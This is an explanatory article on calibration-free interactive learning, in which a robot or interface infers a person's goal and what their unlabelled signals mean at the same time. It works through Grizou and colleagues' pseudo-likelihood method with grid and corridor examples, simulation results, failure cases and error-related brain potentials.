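# Learning what a person wants from signals whose meaning is unknown

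## The problem of teaching a machine that does not know your signals

In interactive learning, a field between machine learning and robotics, a person teaches a machine by responding to its actions with praise, criticism, directions or demonstrations. In nearly all such systems, a designer has decided in advance what the person's signals mean, for example that one button means "correct" and another means "wrong". A smaller group of researchers studies what a machine can learn without being given these meanings, when it has to work out both what the signals mean and what the person wants at the same time.

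Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, describes a robot arm that moves cubes while a person watches. The person has an arrangement of the cubes in mind and, after each move, says one of two words of their choice, for example "dog" when the move helps and "cat" when it does not. When the robot's microphone picks up "dog", the robot does not know which arrangement the person wants or whether "dog" is praise.

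If the robot knew the arrangement, it would know which moves were right and could label every recorded word as "correct" or "wrong". If it knew what the words meant instead, it could rule out the arrangements that conflicted with them. It starts out knowing neither, which Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*. The robot has to estimate two things together. The task model describes what the person wants done, and the feedback model describes how the person's signals depend on what the person wants and on what the robot did. "Dog" is an unlabelled signal, which means that the robot can detect it but hasn't been told its meaning.

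### Calibration and what it costs

The usual solution is to establish what the signals mean before trying to learn what the person wants. With buttons, the designer prints a label on each. Nobody can write a rule by hand that gives the meaning of speech, gestures or brain activity, so engineers train a decoder, a function from the raw signal to a meaning, on examples whose meanings they already know. They collect these examples in a separate session called calibration. A signal means whatever the person intended by it, and no instrument records intentions, so the experimenter tells the person what to intend. In *The Open Vault Challenge*, Grizou (2019) calls these sessions "often tedious".

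Calibration is most burdensome for brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. One signal they use is the error-related potential (ErrP), an electrical response to perceiving an error that can be measured at the scalp. Grizou and colleagues say that calibrating an ErrP decoder takes 30 to 40 minutes, after which it reads about 80% of responses correctly. They tested calibration sets of 200, 300 and 400 labelled examples, and the person makes no progress on their task while the machine collects them. In one simulated run on recorded brain signals, a system with no calibration identified its first task after 85 steps. By then, a system that needed 400 examples would have been about a fifth of the way through its calibration.

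Calibration times in clinical studies are of the same order. *BCI move* (Hammond, Rowley and colleagues, 2025) followed nine children and teenagers with severe physical disabilities who learned to drive a powered mobility device by imagining actions such as kicking a ball. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, of which calibration took an average of 16 minutes and 21 seconds, ranging from about 3 to 42 minutes. Calibration did not get shorter with practice, though most of the children added a second command, which lengthens the procedure. In about a tenth of the sessions (10 in all), the team had to restart calibration because the child moved too much or could not produce a consistent mental command. *Neurophysiological screening of individual variability for robust decoding in c-VEP-based BCI* still lists calibration of up to 40 minutes as a persistent limitation.

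Implanted electrodes have greatly reduced the need for daily calibration. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report on a man with paralysis who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. His speech decoder needed little or no daily calibration because the software kept recalibrating it in the background, while his cursor decoder still needed a short routine each day. Background recalibration keeps a working decoder accurate but does not produce the initial decoder.

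Fixing the meanings of signals in advance has drawbacks even when it takes no time. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, point out that encoding a signal's meaning takes engineering skill, which excludes ordinary users, and that a predefined set of signals restricts how people can teach.

### A task on a small grid

The standard way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process (MDP). Grizou and colleagues use a five-by-five grid with one agent. The state $s$ is the cell the agent occupies. The action $a$ is one of five: up, down, left, right or stay. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each action in each state. It specifies the task, so a different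 goal cell means a different reward function. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best it can do afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state when the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the goal lies three cells to the left in the same row and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other step earns 0. Moving left is then worth 0.81, staying put 0.73, and moving in any other direction 0.66, so the optimal policy moves left.

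The grid has 25 cells and so 25 possible tasks, and a standard algorithm computes the optimal policy for each. From these policies, the agent can determine whether a given move is "correct" or "wrong" for each task. This only helps if the list of possible tasks includes the one the person has in mind. This holds on the grid, but in a kitchen somebody has to write the list.

### Inferring the task when the decoder is known

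Suppose calibration has gone well and the agent has a decoder, $\theta$. It takes action $a$ in state $s$ and records a signal $e$. Bayes' rule then updates its belief in each task $\xi$:

$$p(\xi \mid e,s,a,\theta) \;\propto\; p(\xi)\sum_{l} p(e \mid l,\theta)\;p(l \mid s,a,\xi)$$

The sum runs over the possible meanings $l$, here "correct" and "wrong". The first factor is the agent's belief before the signal arrived, which usually starts out equal for all tasks. The middle factor comes from the decoder and is the probability of this signal under each meaning. The last factor is the chance that the person means $l$ if $\xi$ is the task. Grizou and colleagues set the chance of "correct" at $1-\alpha$ when the action is optimal for $\xi$ and at $\alpha$ when it is not, with $\alpha = 0.1$ to allow for slips.

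An agent is in a row with a possible goal at each end, and both are equally likely at first. The person gives the right signal 90% of the time, and a decoder reads it correctly 80% of the time. The agent moves left, and the decoder returns "correct". The probability of that reading is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the goal is on the left, and 0.26 if it is on the right. The probability that the goal is on the left therefore rises from 50% to 74%. A second such reading raises it to 89% and a third to 96%, provided the errors are independent.

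Without a decoder, the agent does not know what the person's signals mean. Suppose it moves left three times and hears "dog" each time. The goal could be on the left, with "dog" meaning correct, or on the right, with "dog" meaning wrong. Both explanations fit equally well, and moving back and forth between the two goals will never show which is right. Grizou and colleagues address this by having the agent take a wider range of actions and then looking for the task under which the signals have consistent meanings.

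### Noisy choices

An error rate such as $\alpha$ treats all slips alike, yet people slip more often when the options are close. The most common model of this is the Boltzmann, or noisy, choice rule:

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of the choice})$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. In the grid example, under the rule, a person controlling the agent three cells from the goal would steer left with probability 20% at $\beta = 0$, 48% at $\beta = 10$ and 98% at $\beta = 50$. Only the product of $\beta$ and the values matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

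Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. They also show that many kinds of human behaviour fit the same form. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch has chosen stopping the robot over letting it continue, so the robot can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward function, just as it would after a comparison or a demonstration.

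According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting $\beta$ too high is especially harmful, and estimating it from data helps. A high $\beta$ is harmful because it makes a single careless step to the right on the grid strong evidence that the goal is not on the left.

More importantly here, the rule also requires a grounding function, which maps each thing the person could have done to something the robot could do. Jeon and colleagues need this map because rewards attach only to robot behaviour. The map is fairly clear for the off switch but missing for "dog".

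Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains language models on people's judgements, does not require inferring what a signal means, because the interface fixes its meaning in advance. An annotator picks one of two answers to a prompt, and the software records the pick as "this answer is better". *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard model, which is the noisy choice rule with two options. The probability of preferring the first answer is a logistic function of $\beta(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers. Training estimates the rewards, while developers normally hold $\beta$ constant across all annotators and comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate how likely each pick is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give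 suspect picks a lower $\beta$. Because their $\beta$ stays between 0 and 1, a suspect pick can count for less, but it can never count as a preference for the other answer.

### Kinds of signal

Whether a person intends a signal to teach is separate from whether the machine can interpret it. A person may deliberately use a word to instruct a robot that has not been told what the word means. Someone who winces as the robot swings towards a vase is not trying to teach it, but a system trained on faces may still interpret the wince well enough.

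| | Machine can read the signal | Machine cannot yet read it |
|---|---|---|
| Person means to teach | Pressing a button marked "correct" | Saying "dog" after a good move |
| Person does not mean to teach | A wince, for a system trained on faces | A new user's brain response to an error |

Part of the confusion comes from the word "implicit". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any signal that needs a statistical model to translate it, so a deliberate gesture counts as implicit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it for behaviour that is a by-product of people pursuing their own ends. The survey's sense is more useful for this problem because it leaves open whether the machine can interpret the signal. It can also include silence, when a person sees no need to step in.

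What a machine can infer from a signal depends on whether the person meant to send it. Lopes notes in the 2011 slides *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that teachers reward more than they punish, apparently to motivate as well as to inform, and that they change their methods as they form an idea of how the machine learns. Teachers also differ in their feedback strategy, meaning when they praise, criticise or say nothing. An involuntary wince involves no such strategy, but it may have nothing to do with the robot. At best it is a rough sign of the latent reward, the person's true satisfaction with an action, which the machine never observes.

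Deliberate signals can be evaluative feedback or instructions. Najar and colleagues define evaluative feedback as communicating whether an action already performed was correct, and an instruction as communicating the action to perform in a given state. If the robot has just turned left, "wrong" is evaluative feedback and a finger pointing right is an instruction. On the five-action grid, "wrong" still leaves four actions to try, whereas an instruction leaves one. But instructions there have five possible meanings, while evaluative feedback has two. Grizou and colleagues note that more meanings take more examples to learn, and suggest keeping the number of meanings small for brain signals. A robot that hears an unfamiliar word may not know whether it is feedback or an instruction. "Dog" after a left turn could mean "good" or "now go up".

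### The 2011 statement of the problem

Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011), in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, posed the problem of learning a task from a teacher whose way of giving feedback is unknown and noisy. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Their learner had to estimate the task and the teacher's protocol together, and then also the meanings of new words.

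In the scenario on Lopes's slides, a simulated robot has to find out which object to pick up and where to take it. It can move in four directions, pick up and release. The teacher uses 16 symbols, and the robot knows eight of them at the start. In one example, the teacher answers a grasp with the unfamiliar word "AgarraVer". If the robot assumes a particular task and protocol, the word has to mean "Grasp1", the name of a different grasp. Under another assumption it could mean something else, so each hypothesis about the task implies its own set of word meanings.

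In computational experiments without human teachers, the learner could recover the task from noisy and ambiguous feedback, and it needed less training when it chose informative actions. It still relied on the eight known symbols, a small calibration done beforehand. Grizou and colleagues date the next step to 2013, when Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer removed the known symbols and had the learner interpret raw signals, such as recorded speech, instead of clean symbols.

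## Finding the task under which the signals make sense

A robot that knows none of the person's symbols can still rely on the person being consistent. Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* (2014), explains the idea with a maze. A visitor knows the way to every exit but may open only one door, and only one door hides a treasure. An old man who knows the right door calls out a direction at each junction, in a language the visitor does not speak.

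The visitor can test each door in turn. If the treasure is behind the north door, the old man should have used one word wherever the way to that door goes left and another wherever it goes right. If it is behind a different door, interpreting his words as directions to the north door would make the same word mean "left" at some junctions and "right" at others. The door for which each word has a single meaning is probably the right one, and finding it also shows the visitor what the two words mean. Grizou states the underlying assumption that the person is guiding the machine towards one goal and uses the same signal to mean the same thing.

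The machine also doesn't have to search through every possible dictionary, because each task implies its own labels for the signals. With 25 tasks, it only has to compare 25 sets of labels. Eight unknown words that each mean "correct" or "wrong" allow 256 dictionaries, so searching them all would mean checking 6,400 pairs of task and dictionary. With raw sound, the number of possible dictionaries is unlimited.

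### One decoder for each possible task

The method of Grizou and colleagues works as follows.

1. The agent starts with a list of possible tasks and computes the best policy for each.
2. It takes an action and stores the state, the action and the signal that followed.
3. For each task, it labels every stored signal with the meaning the signal would have if that were the person's task. With 25 tasks, it now has 25 copies of the same signals, each with different labels.
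4. It trains a separate decoder on each copy.
5. It scores each task by how well its decoder predicts signals that were not in the training data. To do this, it leaves out one signal at a time, trains on the rest and checks the prediction for the missing one.
6. It accepts a task once the task's score is far enough ahead of all the others. Until then, it goes back to step 2.

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, in which the goal is cell 1, 3 or 5. After each move, the person hums, and the agent records the pitch as a number above or below the person's usual pitch. It doesn't know whether a high hum is good or bad. After four moves, it has these signals and labels:

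| Move | Signal | Label if the goal is 1 | Label if the goal is 3 | Label if the goal is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 to 3 | 1.1 | correct | correct | wrong |
| 4 to 5 | −0.8 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 2 to 1 | −1.2 | correct | wrong | wrong |

If the goal is 3, both "correct" signals are high hums and both "wrong" signals are low hums. If the goal is 1 or 5, each label covers one high hum and one low hum.

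To turn this into a score, let the decoder be one Gaussian (a bell curve) per label, with variance 1 and its centre at the average of the training signals with that label. After dropping a constant that is the same for every signal, the log score of a signal $e$ under a curve with centre $m$ is $-(e-m)^2/2$. Under goal 3, when 0.9 is left out, 1.1 is the only remaining "correct" signal, so the curve is centred on 1.1 and 0.9 scores −0.02. Leaving out 1.1 also gives −0.02, and the two low signals give −0.08 each, so the total for goal 3 is −0.20.

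Under goal 1, the agent has to predict 1.1 and −1.2 from each other, and 0.9 and −0.8 from each other, which gives a total of −8.18. Goal 5 has the same total because it reverses goal 1's labels. Goal 3 therefore fits the signals about 2,900 times better than goal 1 or goal 5. The agent has also learned that a high hum means "correct".

### The pseudo-likelihood

The full score allows for mistakes by both the person and the decoder. For a record $D_M$ of $M$ steps and a task $\xi$, it is

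$$P(D_M \mid \xi) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{l_c}\sum_{l} p(e_i \mid l_c,\theta_{-i})\; p(l_c \mid l,\theta_{-i})\; p(l \mid s_i,a_i,\xi)$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ is the decoder for task $\xi$, trained on every signal except number $i$. As in Bayes' rule for a known decoder, the first factor is the density of the signal under a meaning, and the last is the chance that the person means $l$. The new middle factor is the chance that the decoder returns meaning $l_c$ for a signal with label $l$, which the agent estimates from the decoder's error rates. The corridor calculation is the special case in which neither the person nor the decoder makes mistakes.

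The middle factor matters because wrong labels usually produce a bad decoder. If a decoder is right only half the time, this factor gives both meanings equal weight, and the task's predictions become too vague to score well. Grizou and colleagues call the product a pseudo-likelihood. Each signal has its own decoder, so the product is not the probability of the data under any single model.

A more obvious approach is maximum likelihood, which picks the task and decoder that together make the recorded signals most probable. Grizou and colleagues say this tends to fail because many tasks share most of their labels, since the best routes to neighbouring cells are nearly the same, and because the decoders for different tasks come out much alike when the signals for "correct" and "wrong" overlap. They also tried averaging over all possible decoders, which can be done exactly for Gaussian signals.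 The resulting score depended only on how widely the signals under each label were spread. On both artificial and recorded brain signals, this was not enough to find the task when the signals for the two meanings overlapped.

If the agent in the corridor trains on all four signals and then scores the same four, instead of leaving signals out, each signal pulls the centre of its curve towards itself. This makes wrong labels look better than they are. Goal 3 scores −0.05 and the other two score about −2.05, so goal 3 fits only about seven times better, compared with 2,900 times when signals are left out. The difference shrinks as examples accumulate, so leaving signals out matters most early on and when each signal has many features.

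### Accepting a task and reusing its labels

To decide when to stop, the agent compares each task with every other task, one pair at a time, and keeps the worst result:

$$W^{\xi_t} = \min_{x \neq t} \frac{P(D_M \mid \xi_t)}{P(D_M \mid \xi_t) + P(D_M \mid \xi_x)}$$

It accepts task $\xi_t$ when this number passes a threshold between 0.5 and 1. Grizou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, so the accepted task must fit at least nine times better than its closest rival. In the corridor, the number for goal 3 is 0.9997.

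A value of 0.9 can correspond to a probability well below 90% that the leading task is the right one. On a grid with 25 tasks, all 24 rivals could each have one-ninth of the leader's score. If the scores are true likelihoods and all tasks are equally likely at the start, the leader then has a probability of only 27%. In practice most rivals score much lower than that, but a designer who wants a given error rate can't determine it from the threshold alone.

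Once the agent accepts a task, it carries the task out and the person moves on to another. The agent treats the labels from the accepted task as true and copies them to all the other tasks on its list, so every task begins the next round with the same examples and the same decoder. In the corridor, suppose the person's next goal is cell 5, and a move from 4 to 5 brings a hum of 1.0. The agent already knows that high hums mean "correct", so this one signal makes goal 5 about seven times more likely than goal 1 or 3.

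The agent continues to label new signals separately for each task until it accepts the next task, so the decoder keeps improving. But if the agent accepts the wrong first task, it copies the wrong labels to every task on the list and starts the next round with a bad decoder. Only the person's signals could reveal the mistake, because the agent never gets a separate measure of whether it succeeded.

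### Ties between opposite readings

Four moves can also leave the agent unable to decide. Suppose that moves to the right give 0.9 (from 2 to 3) and 1.1 (from 4 to 5), while moves to the left give −0.8 (from 4 to 3) and −1.2 (from 2 to 1). Goal 3 now scores −8.18, which effectively rules it out. Moves to the right are correct if the goal is 5 and wrong if it is 1, so the signals fit goal 5 with a high hum meaning "correct" just as well as they fit goal 1 with a high hum meaning "wrong". Both goals score −0.20, so the normalised likelihood of each is 0.5, and it stays near 0.5 however many more times the agent moves left and right.

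The agent can break the tie by staying in cell 3, which is a mistake under both goals. The person's response therefore shows what "wrong" sounds like. If the response is a hum of −1.0, goal 5 scores −0.13 and goal 1 scores −3.18, which raises the normalised likelihood of goal 5 to 0.95, above the threshold. An agent that already had a decoder could not distinguish goals 1 and 5 by staying there, because it would expect "wrong" under both.

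Grizou and colleagues explain the same problem with a T-shaped world of seven cells, where the possible goals are the two ends of the crossbar. The person wants the left end and responds to each move with a signal that has two features, so each signal is a point on a plane. If the agent only moves left and right along the crossbar, the points form two clusters, and either goal can explain them if the meanings of the clusters are swapped. If it only moves up and down the trunk, each signal has the same meaning under both goals, since the way to either end leads up the trunk. The agent then learns which cluster means "correct" but nothing about the goal. It can identify the goal only by moving along both the crossbar and the trunk.

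In the T, an agent could calibrate itself in the trunk before moving to the crossbar. The five-by-five grid has no such place, because any cell may be the goal and no action has the same meaning under all 25 tasks. The agent therefore has to learn about the task and what the signals mean at the same time.

### Choosing informative actions

Two tasks can disagree about what the next signal will mean and still lead the agent to expect the same signal. This is what happens on the crossbar. Grizou and colleagues therefore measure how far the tasks differ in the signal they predict. For a task $\xi$, the predicted density of a signal $e$ after action $a$ in state $s$ is

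$$J^{\xi}(s,a,e) = \sum_{l_c}\sum_{l} p(e \mid l_c,\theta)\; p(l_c \mid l,\theta)\; p(l \mid s,a,\xi)$$

This is one factor of the pseudo-likelihood, applied to a signal that has not yet arrived. The uncertainty of an action is the variance of these predictions across the $T$ tasks on the list, weighted by the normalised likelihood $W$ of each task and added up over possible signals:

$$U(s,a) \approx \sum_{e} \operatorname{Var}_{W}\left[J^{\xi_1}(s,a,e),\dots,J^{\xi_T}(s,a,e)\right]$$

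The agent can't know which signal will come next, so it uses signals it has already received. In the experiments, it drew 20 of them at random.

In the tied corridor, the agent is in cell 3 and goal 3 has almost no weight left, which leaves goals 1 and 5 to compare. If the agent moves right, the past signal 0.9 has a density of 0.40 under both goals, so the variance is zero. If the agent stays put, the density is 0.40 under goal 1 and 0.07 under goal 5, so the uncertainty is higher.

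The agent adds $U$ to its planning as an exploration bonus, a temporary reward for visiting places where it expects to learn something. It can then cross several uninformative cells to reach an informative one. When a task passes the threshold, the agent drops the bonus and heads for the goal. When the decoder is known, the formula reduces to a measure of uncertainty about the task alone, which Lopes and colleagues used in 2011.

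Work on human-robot collaboration still uses that simpler kind of planning where the robot can observe what the person does. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot steer a person towards states in which their possible goals call for different next actions. These states correspond to the crossbar of the T, and they are enough here because the robot sees the person's action directly and knows which goals it fits. When the meaning of the signals is unknown, visiting only such states can produce a tie.

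### Results with simulated signals

Grizou and colleagues tested the method on the five-by-five grid with 25 possible goals. They drew artificial signals for "correct" and "wrong" from two Gaussian clouds, with 1,000 examples of each and 2, 5, 10 or 30 features per signal. Some clouds overlapped more than others. The researchers graded each set of signals by the accuracy a decoder would reach if trained on the true labels. They ran each simulation 100 times, for up to 500 steps each time.

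The agent began scoring tasks only after it had collected ten more signals than there were features in each signal, because the Gaussian estimates need more examples than features. With 30 features, it waited 40 steps. The method removes the separate calibration session, but the agent still needs a minimum amount of data before it can decide anything.

On signals with 30 features, the researchers compared four ways of choosing actions:

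- The bonus for uncertainty about task and signals together identified the first task in the fewest steps.
- A bonus for uncertainty about the task alone did worse. It sends the agent to places where the tasks disagree about meanings, even if they predict the same signal.
- Random actions did fairly well, since wandering around a small open grid provides both kinds of information.
- A greedy agent, which always acts on the task that currently looks most likely, rarely managed to separate the tasks.

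The greedy agent fails because it only takes actions that are correct under the task it favours. Suppose it favours cell 5 while the person wants cell 1. It moves right, hears a low hum each time, and labels every low hum "correct". It never tries a move that would be wrong if cell 5 were the goal, so it gets no examples that could contradict this reading. Grizou also reports good results from an agent that acted greedily half the time and randomly the other half.

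Grizou and colleagues expected planning to matter more in a complicated maze, where an agent that wanders at random would take longer to reach the informative places. They left that test for later, so the grid results show the advantage of planning only in a world that is easy to explore at random.

Signal quality mattered much more than the number of features. Below 60% decoder accuracy, the agent could not identify a task with confidence in 500 steps. Above 90%, it completed more than 30 tasks on average in that time, including the walk to each goal. The first task took longest because the agent had to learn what the signals meant while identifying the task.

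Much of the failure below 60% accuracy occurs because the signals carry so little information. Picking one of 25 tasks takes about 4.6 bits, and a decoder that is right 55% of the time provides only about 0.007 bits per reading. Even an agent that had this decoder from the start and chose its actions perfectly would need about 640 readings if it used only the decoder's classifications. At 80% accuracy, it would need about 17.

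The agent also rarely chose wrongly. Across all the artificial data, Grizou and colleagues counted nine cases in which the first task it identified was wrong, five at accuracies of 70% to 80% and four at 80% to 90%. When the signals were poor, the agent mostly kept collecting evidence, whereas a fixed calibration session ends after a set number of examples, however bad they are. The method also worked on recorded brain signals, and in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou and colleagues, 2014), four people used it to steer an agent in a virtual world.

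### Spoken words

The first version of the method, in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013), used speech. It used the pick-and-place robot and the cube task described earlier. The teacher spoke words the robot did not know, which could be feedback, such as "good" or "bad", or guidance, such as "go left".

The researchers demonstrated the method on a real robot arm but measured performance in simulation, using recorded spoken words and a model of the task. The simulated robot learned the task and the words together. Its speed depended on the type of decoder and the rule for choosing actions. It then learned a second task much faster, because it could label the words from the first task and train an ordinary decoder on them. The 2013 version froze that decoder for all later tasks, while the 2014 version uses the same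 equations throughout and keeps updating.

Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer also found that unknown words helped a robot that already understood some of the teacher's instructions. The known words narrow down the task, which suggests meanings for the unknown words, and the newly interpreted words then provide further evidence about the task. A system with a few labelled buttons could therefore also learn from what its user says while pressing them.

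Recordings make the problem easier because a recorded "dog" sounds the same whatever the robot has just done. A live teacher may shout, slow down or switch to another word when the robot makes a mistake. The speech results therefore show that the method can cope with natural variation in sound, but not how well it would cope with a teacher who reacts to the robot's mistakes.

### Entering a code with unmarked buttons

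In the vault demonstration, Grizou used the method to enter a four-digit code. The screen shows some digits in yellow and the others in grey, and the user presses a button to indicate the colour of the digit they have in mind. At the harder levels, the buttons have no colours, and the user decides privately which button means yellow. For each possible digit, the vault computes what colour each press so far would have meant. It then picks the digit for which each button would always have meant the same colour.

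The list of tasks is complete here because a digit has only ten possible values. But if 3 and 7 always appear in opposite colours, they fit the presses equally well, with the meanings of the buttons swapped. To tell them apart, the vault has to show both in the same colour at least once, just as the agent in the corridor has to stay in cell 3.

Further levels replace the buttons with clicks anywhere on the screen, and *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) extends the idea to sketches and spoken words. Both works are demonstrations rather than experiments, so they show that the method can handle many kinds of input but don't measure how often it makes mistakes.

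*IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) explores a side effect for security, which is that an onlooker can't easily tell which code a user is entering without knowing what the user's actions mean. But the vault isn't given those meanings either. Grizou notes that a video of somebody entering the code contains enough information to work it out, so an attacker with a camera and the same algorithm could recover it.

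### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the person's task is on the list, that each signal keeps its meaning, and that the person responds as the agent expects. Each of these assumptions can fail in the corridor.

Suppose the list contains only cells 1 and 5, but the person wants cell 4. The agent starts in cell 2, moves right twice and hears hums of 0.9 and 1.1. It then moves left twice, hears −0.8 and −1.2, and stays in cell 2 for a hum of −1.0. A person who wanted cell 5 would have given the same responses, so the agent accepts goal 5 with a normalised likelihood of 0.95. The acceptance rule only compares the listed tasks, so it can't reveal that the true task is missing. To get a signal that conflicts with goal 5, the agent would have to stay in cell 4 or move from there to cell 5. It has no reason to do either, because staying in cell 2 distinguishes between the listed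 goals just as well.

A change in what the signals mean can do as much harm. Suppose the person wants cell 3 and at first uses a high hum for "correct". The agent moves from 2 to 3 and hears 0.9, then from 2 to 1 and hears −1.2. The person then swaps the two hums. The agent hears 1.1 after a wrong move from 4 to 5 and −0.8 after a correct move from 4 to 3. These are the same four signals as in the tie between goals 1 and 5, and the true goal scores −8.18. If the agent then stays in cell 3, the person hums −1.0 to mean "correct", and the agent accepts goal 5.

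People seldom reverse their signals, but smaller changes are likely. Grizou and colleagues point out that people may adapt if they think a robot has misunderstood them, and that brain signals vary with the length of the experiment and how often the agent makes mistakes. The agent's behaviour can therefore change the signals it is trying to learn. Their grid simulations used only artificial and prerecorded signals, which cannot respond to the agent, and they left open whether the method could keep up with such changes. In a study in Grizou's thesis, pairs of people had to solve a task together over a restricted channel. They worked out a shared protocol gradually, which suggests that people do not naturally keep their signals fixed while a partner learns them.

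The 10% slip rate allows for a teacher who occasionally presses the wrong button, but not for one who follows a different rule. A teacher who praises the agent only when it reaches the goal responds to good moves along the way as if they were mistakes, and the agent counts these responses against the true task. A teacher who praises everything produces a single cluster of signals, so no task fits the signals much better than the others, and the agent keeps exploring without reaching a decision.

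The person and the agent must also share a set of possible meanings. If the agent allows only "correct" and "wrong", it can't represent "nearly" or "good, but slower". Grizou and colleagues ask whether people want a free choice of signals, given that most are used to being told how to operate a machine. For someone who can comfortably press a labelled button, the method adds uncertainty without any benefit. It is most useful when signals can't be labelled, as with brain signals, or when a person can't use the standard controls.

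### Tasks that are not on a list

Longer lists of tasks quickly require a lot of computation. The agent needs a decoder for each task and, in the most direct calculation, a new training run for each signal it leaves out. For 25 tasks and 500 signals, that is 12,500 training runs. There are far more ways to arrange objects than there are cells on a small grid. Ten different cubes can be arranged in ten places in more than 3.6 million ways.

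Continuous positions are easier to handle than unlimited tasks. The agent can score a task in any space if it can work out whether each action was right for that task. Grizou reports developing methods for continuous states and for an infinite number of tasks. In their 2014 paper, Grizou and colleagues suggest a particle filter as one way to handle unlimited tasks. The agent keeps a limited sample of candidate tasks, drops those that fit badly and replaces them with variations on those that fit well.

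The rule for accepting a task would also have to change for a continuous range of goals. Two target positions a millimetre apart on a table give almost every move the same label, so neither can fit nine times better than the other. An agent that compared targets pair by pair would never accept either one. The agent would have to accept a region of the table instead, and the designer would have to decide how small that region must be for the job.

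Grizou also mentions a method for handling several "interaction frames", for when the agent is unsure how the person is teaching. An agent that doesn't know whether "dog" is feedback or an instruction can label the signals once for each combination of task and frame. On the grid, this doubles the number of decoders from 25 to 50. The agent can still only consider ways of teaching that a designer has thought of. The 2026 proposal for steering people towards informative states also compares candidate goals, so it helps a robot choose among them but does not supply a missing one.

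## Using the brain's response to errors

A system that works out its own decoder is most useful with brain signals, but these are also hard for it to decode. The brain's responses to a good move and a bad one overlap so much that even a trained decoder often confuses them, whereas recordings of "dog" and "cat" sound clearly different.

### What an error-related potential looks like

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, the voltage over the front and centre of the head changes in a typical sequence. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, date the first reports to the early 1990s, when researchers saw this pattern in people who had just made a mistake in a test of reaction speed. Later experiments found similar responses in people watching another person or a machine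 make the mistake.

When a brain-computer interface misreads a command, the brain's average response to the error differs from its average response to a correct result. The difference has a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the result, a larger negative peak at about 250 milliseconds and a larger positive peak at about 320 milliseconds. The signal seems to come from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the frontal part of the brain.

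These peaks show up clearly only in averages over many trials, but a machine has to classify each response by itself, mixed with blinks and unrelated brain activity. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, kept only frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz from three electrodes along the midline of the head. They took the voltages from 200 to 800 milliseconds after each action, at 32 samples a second. Each response becomes a list of 57 numbers, which is the signal $e$ that the agent has to interpret.

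An ErrP needs no deliberate effort, but its strength depends on what the person is doing. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response is weaker when people only watch a device than when they control it, and weaker when errors are common. They also warn that eye movements produce voltages too. If correct moves always went to the right, a decoder could learn to detect the person looking right.

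### Why decoders differ between people and sessions

There is no standard ErrP that a designer could program in. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared published waveforms and found different peaks at different times, even for similar tasks. People watching a cursor showed peaks at 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds, while people watching a robot showed peaks at 300 and 400 milliseconds.

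Anatomy and electrode placement add to the variation. *Deep Learning Decoding of Steady-State Visual Evoked Potential (SSVEP)*, a review of another EEG signal, attributes differences between people to skull thickness, the folding of the cortex and small shifts in electrode position. All three affect the signal recorded at the scalp, so they should matter for ErrPs too. Electrode position also changes whenever the same person puts the cap back on.

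A person's responses can shift within a single visit. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) tested 13 people at the beginning and end of an experiment. The negative peak moved from 224 to 196 milliseconds, probably because people had got used to the task, but decoding accuracy hardly changed. Chavarriaga and colleagues also cite decoders that worked as well several months after calibration as they had at first. Differences between people therefore seem to be a bigger problem for decoding ErrPs than changes in one person over time.

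### Tests on recorded brain signals

Grizou and colleagues first tried their method on recordings from an earlier experiment, in which people watched a device move on a screen and silently judged each move. On the five-by-five grid, they compared the method with agents that calibrated their decoders for the first 200, 300 or 400 steps and then stopped updating them.

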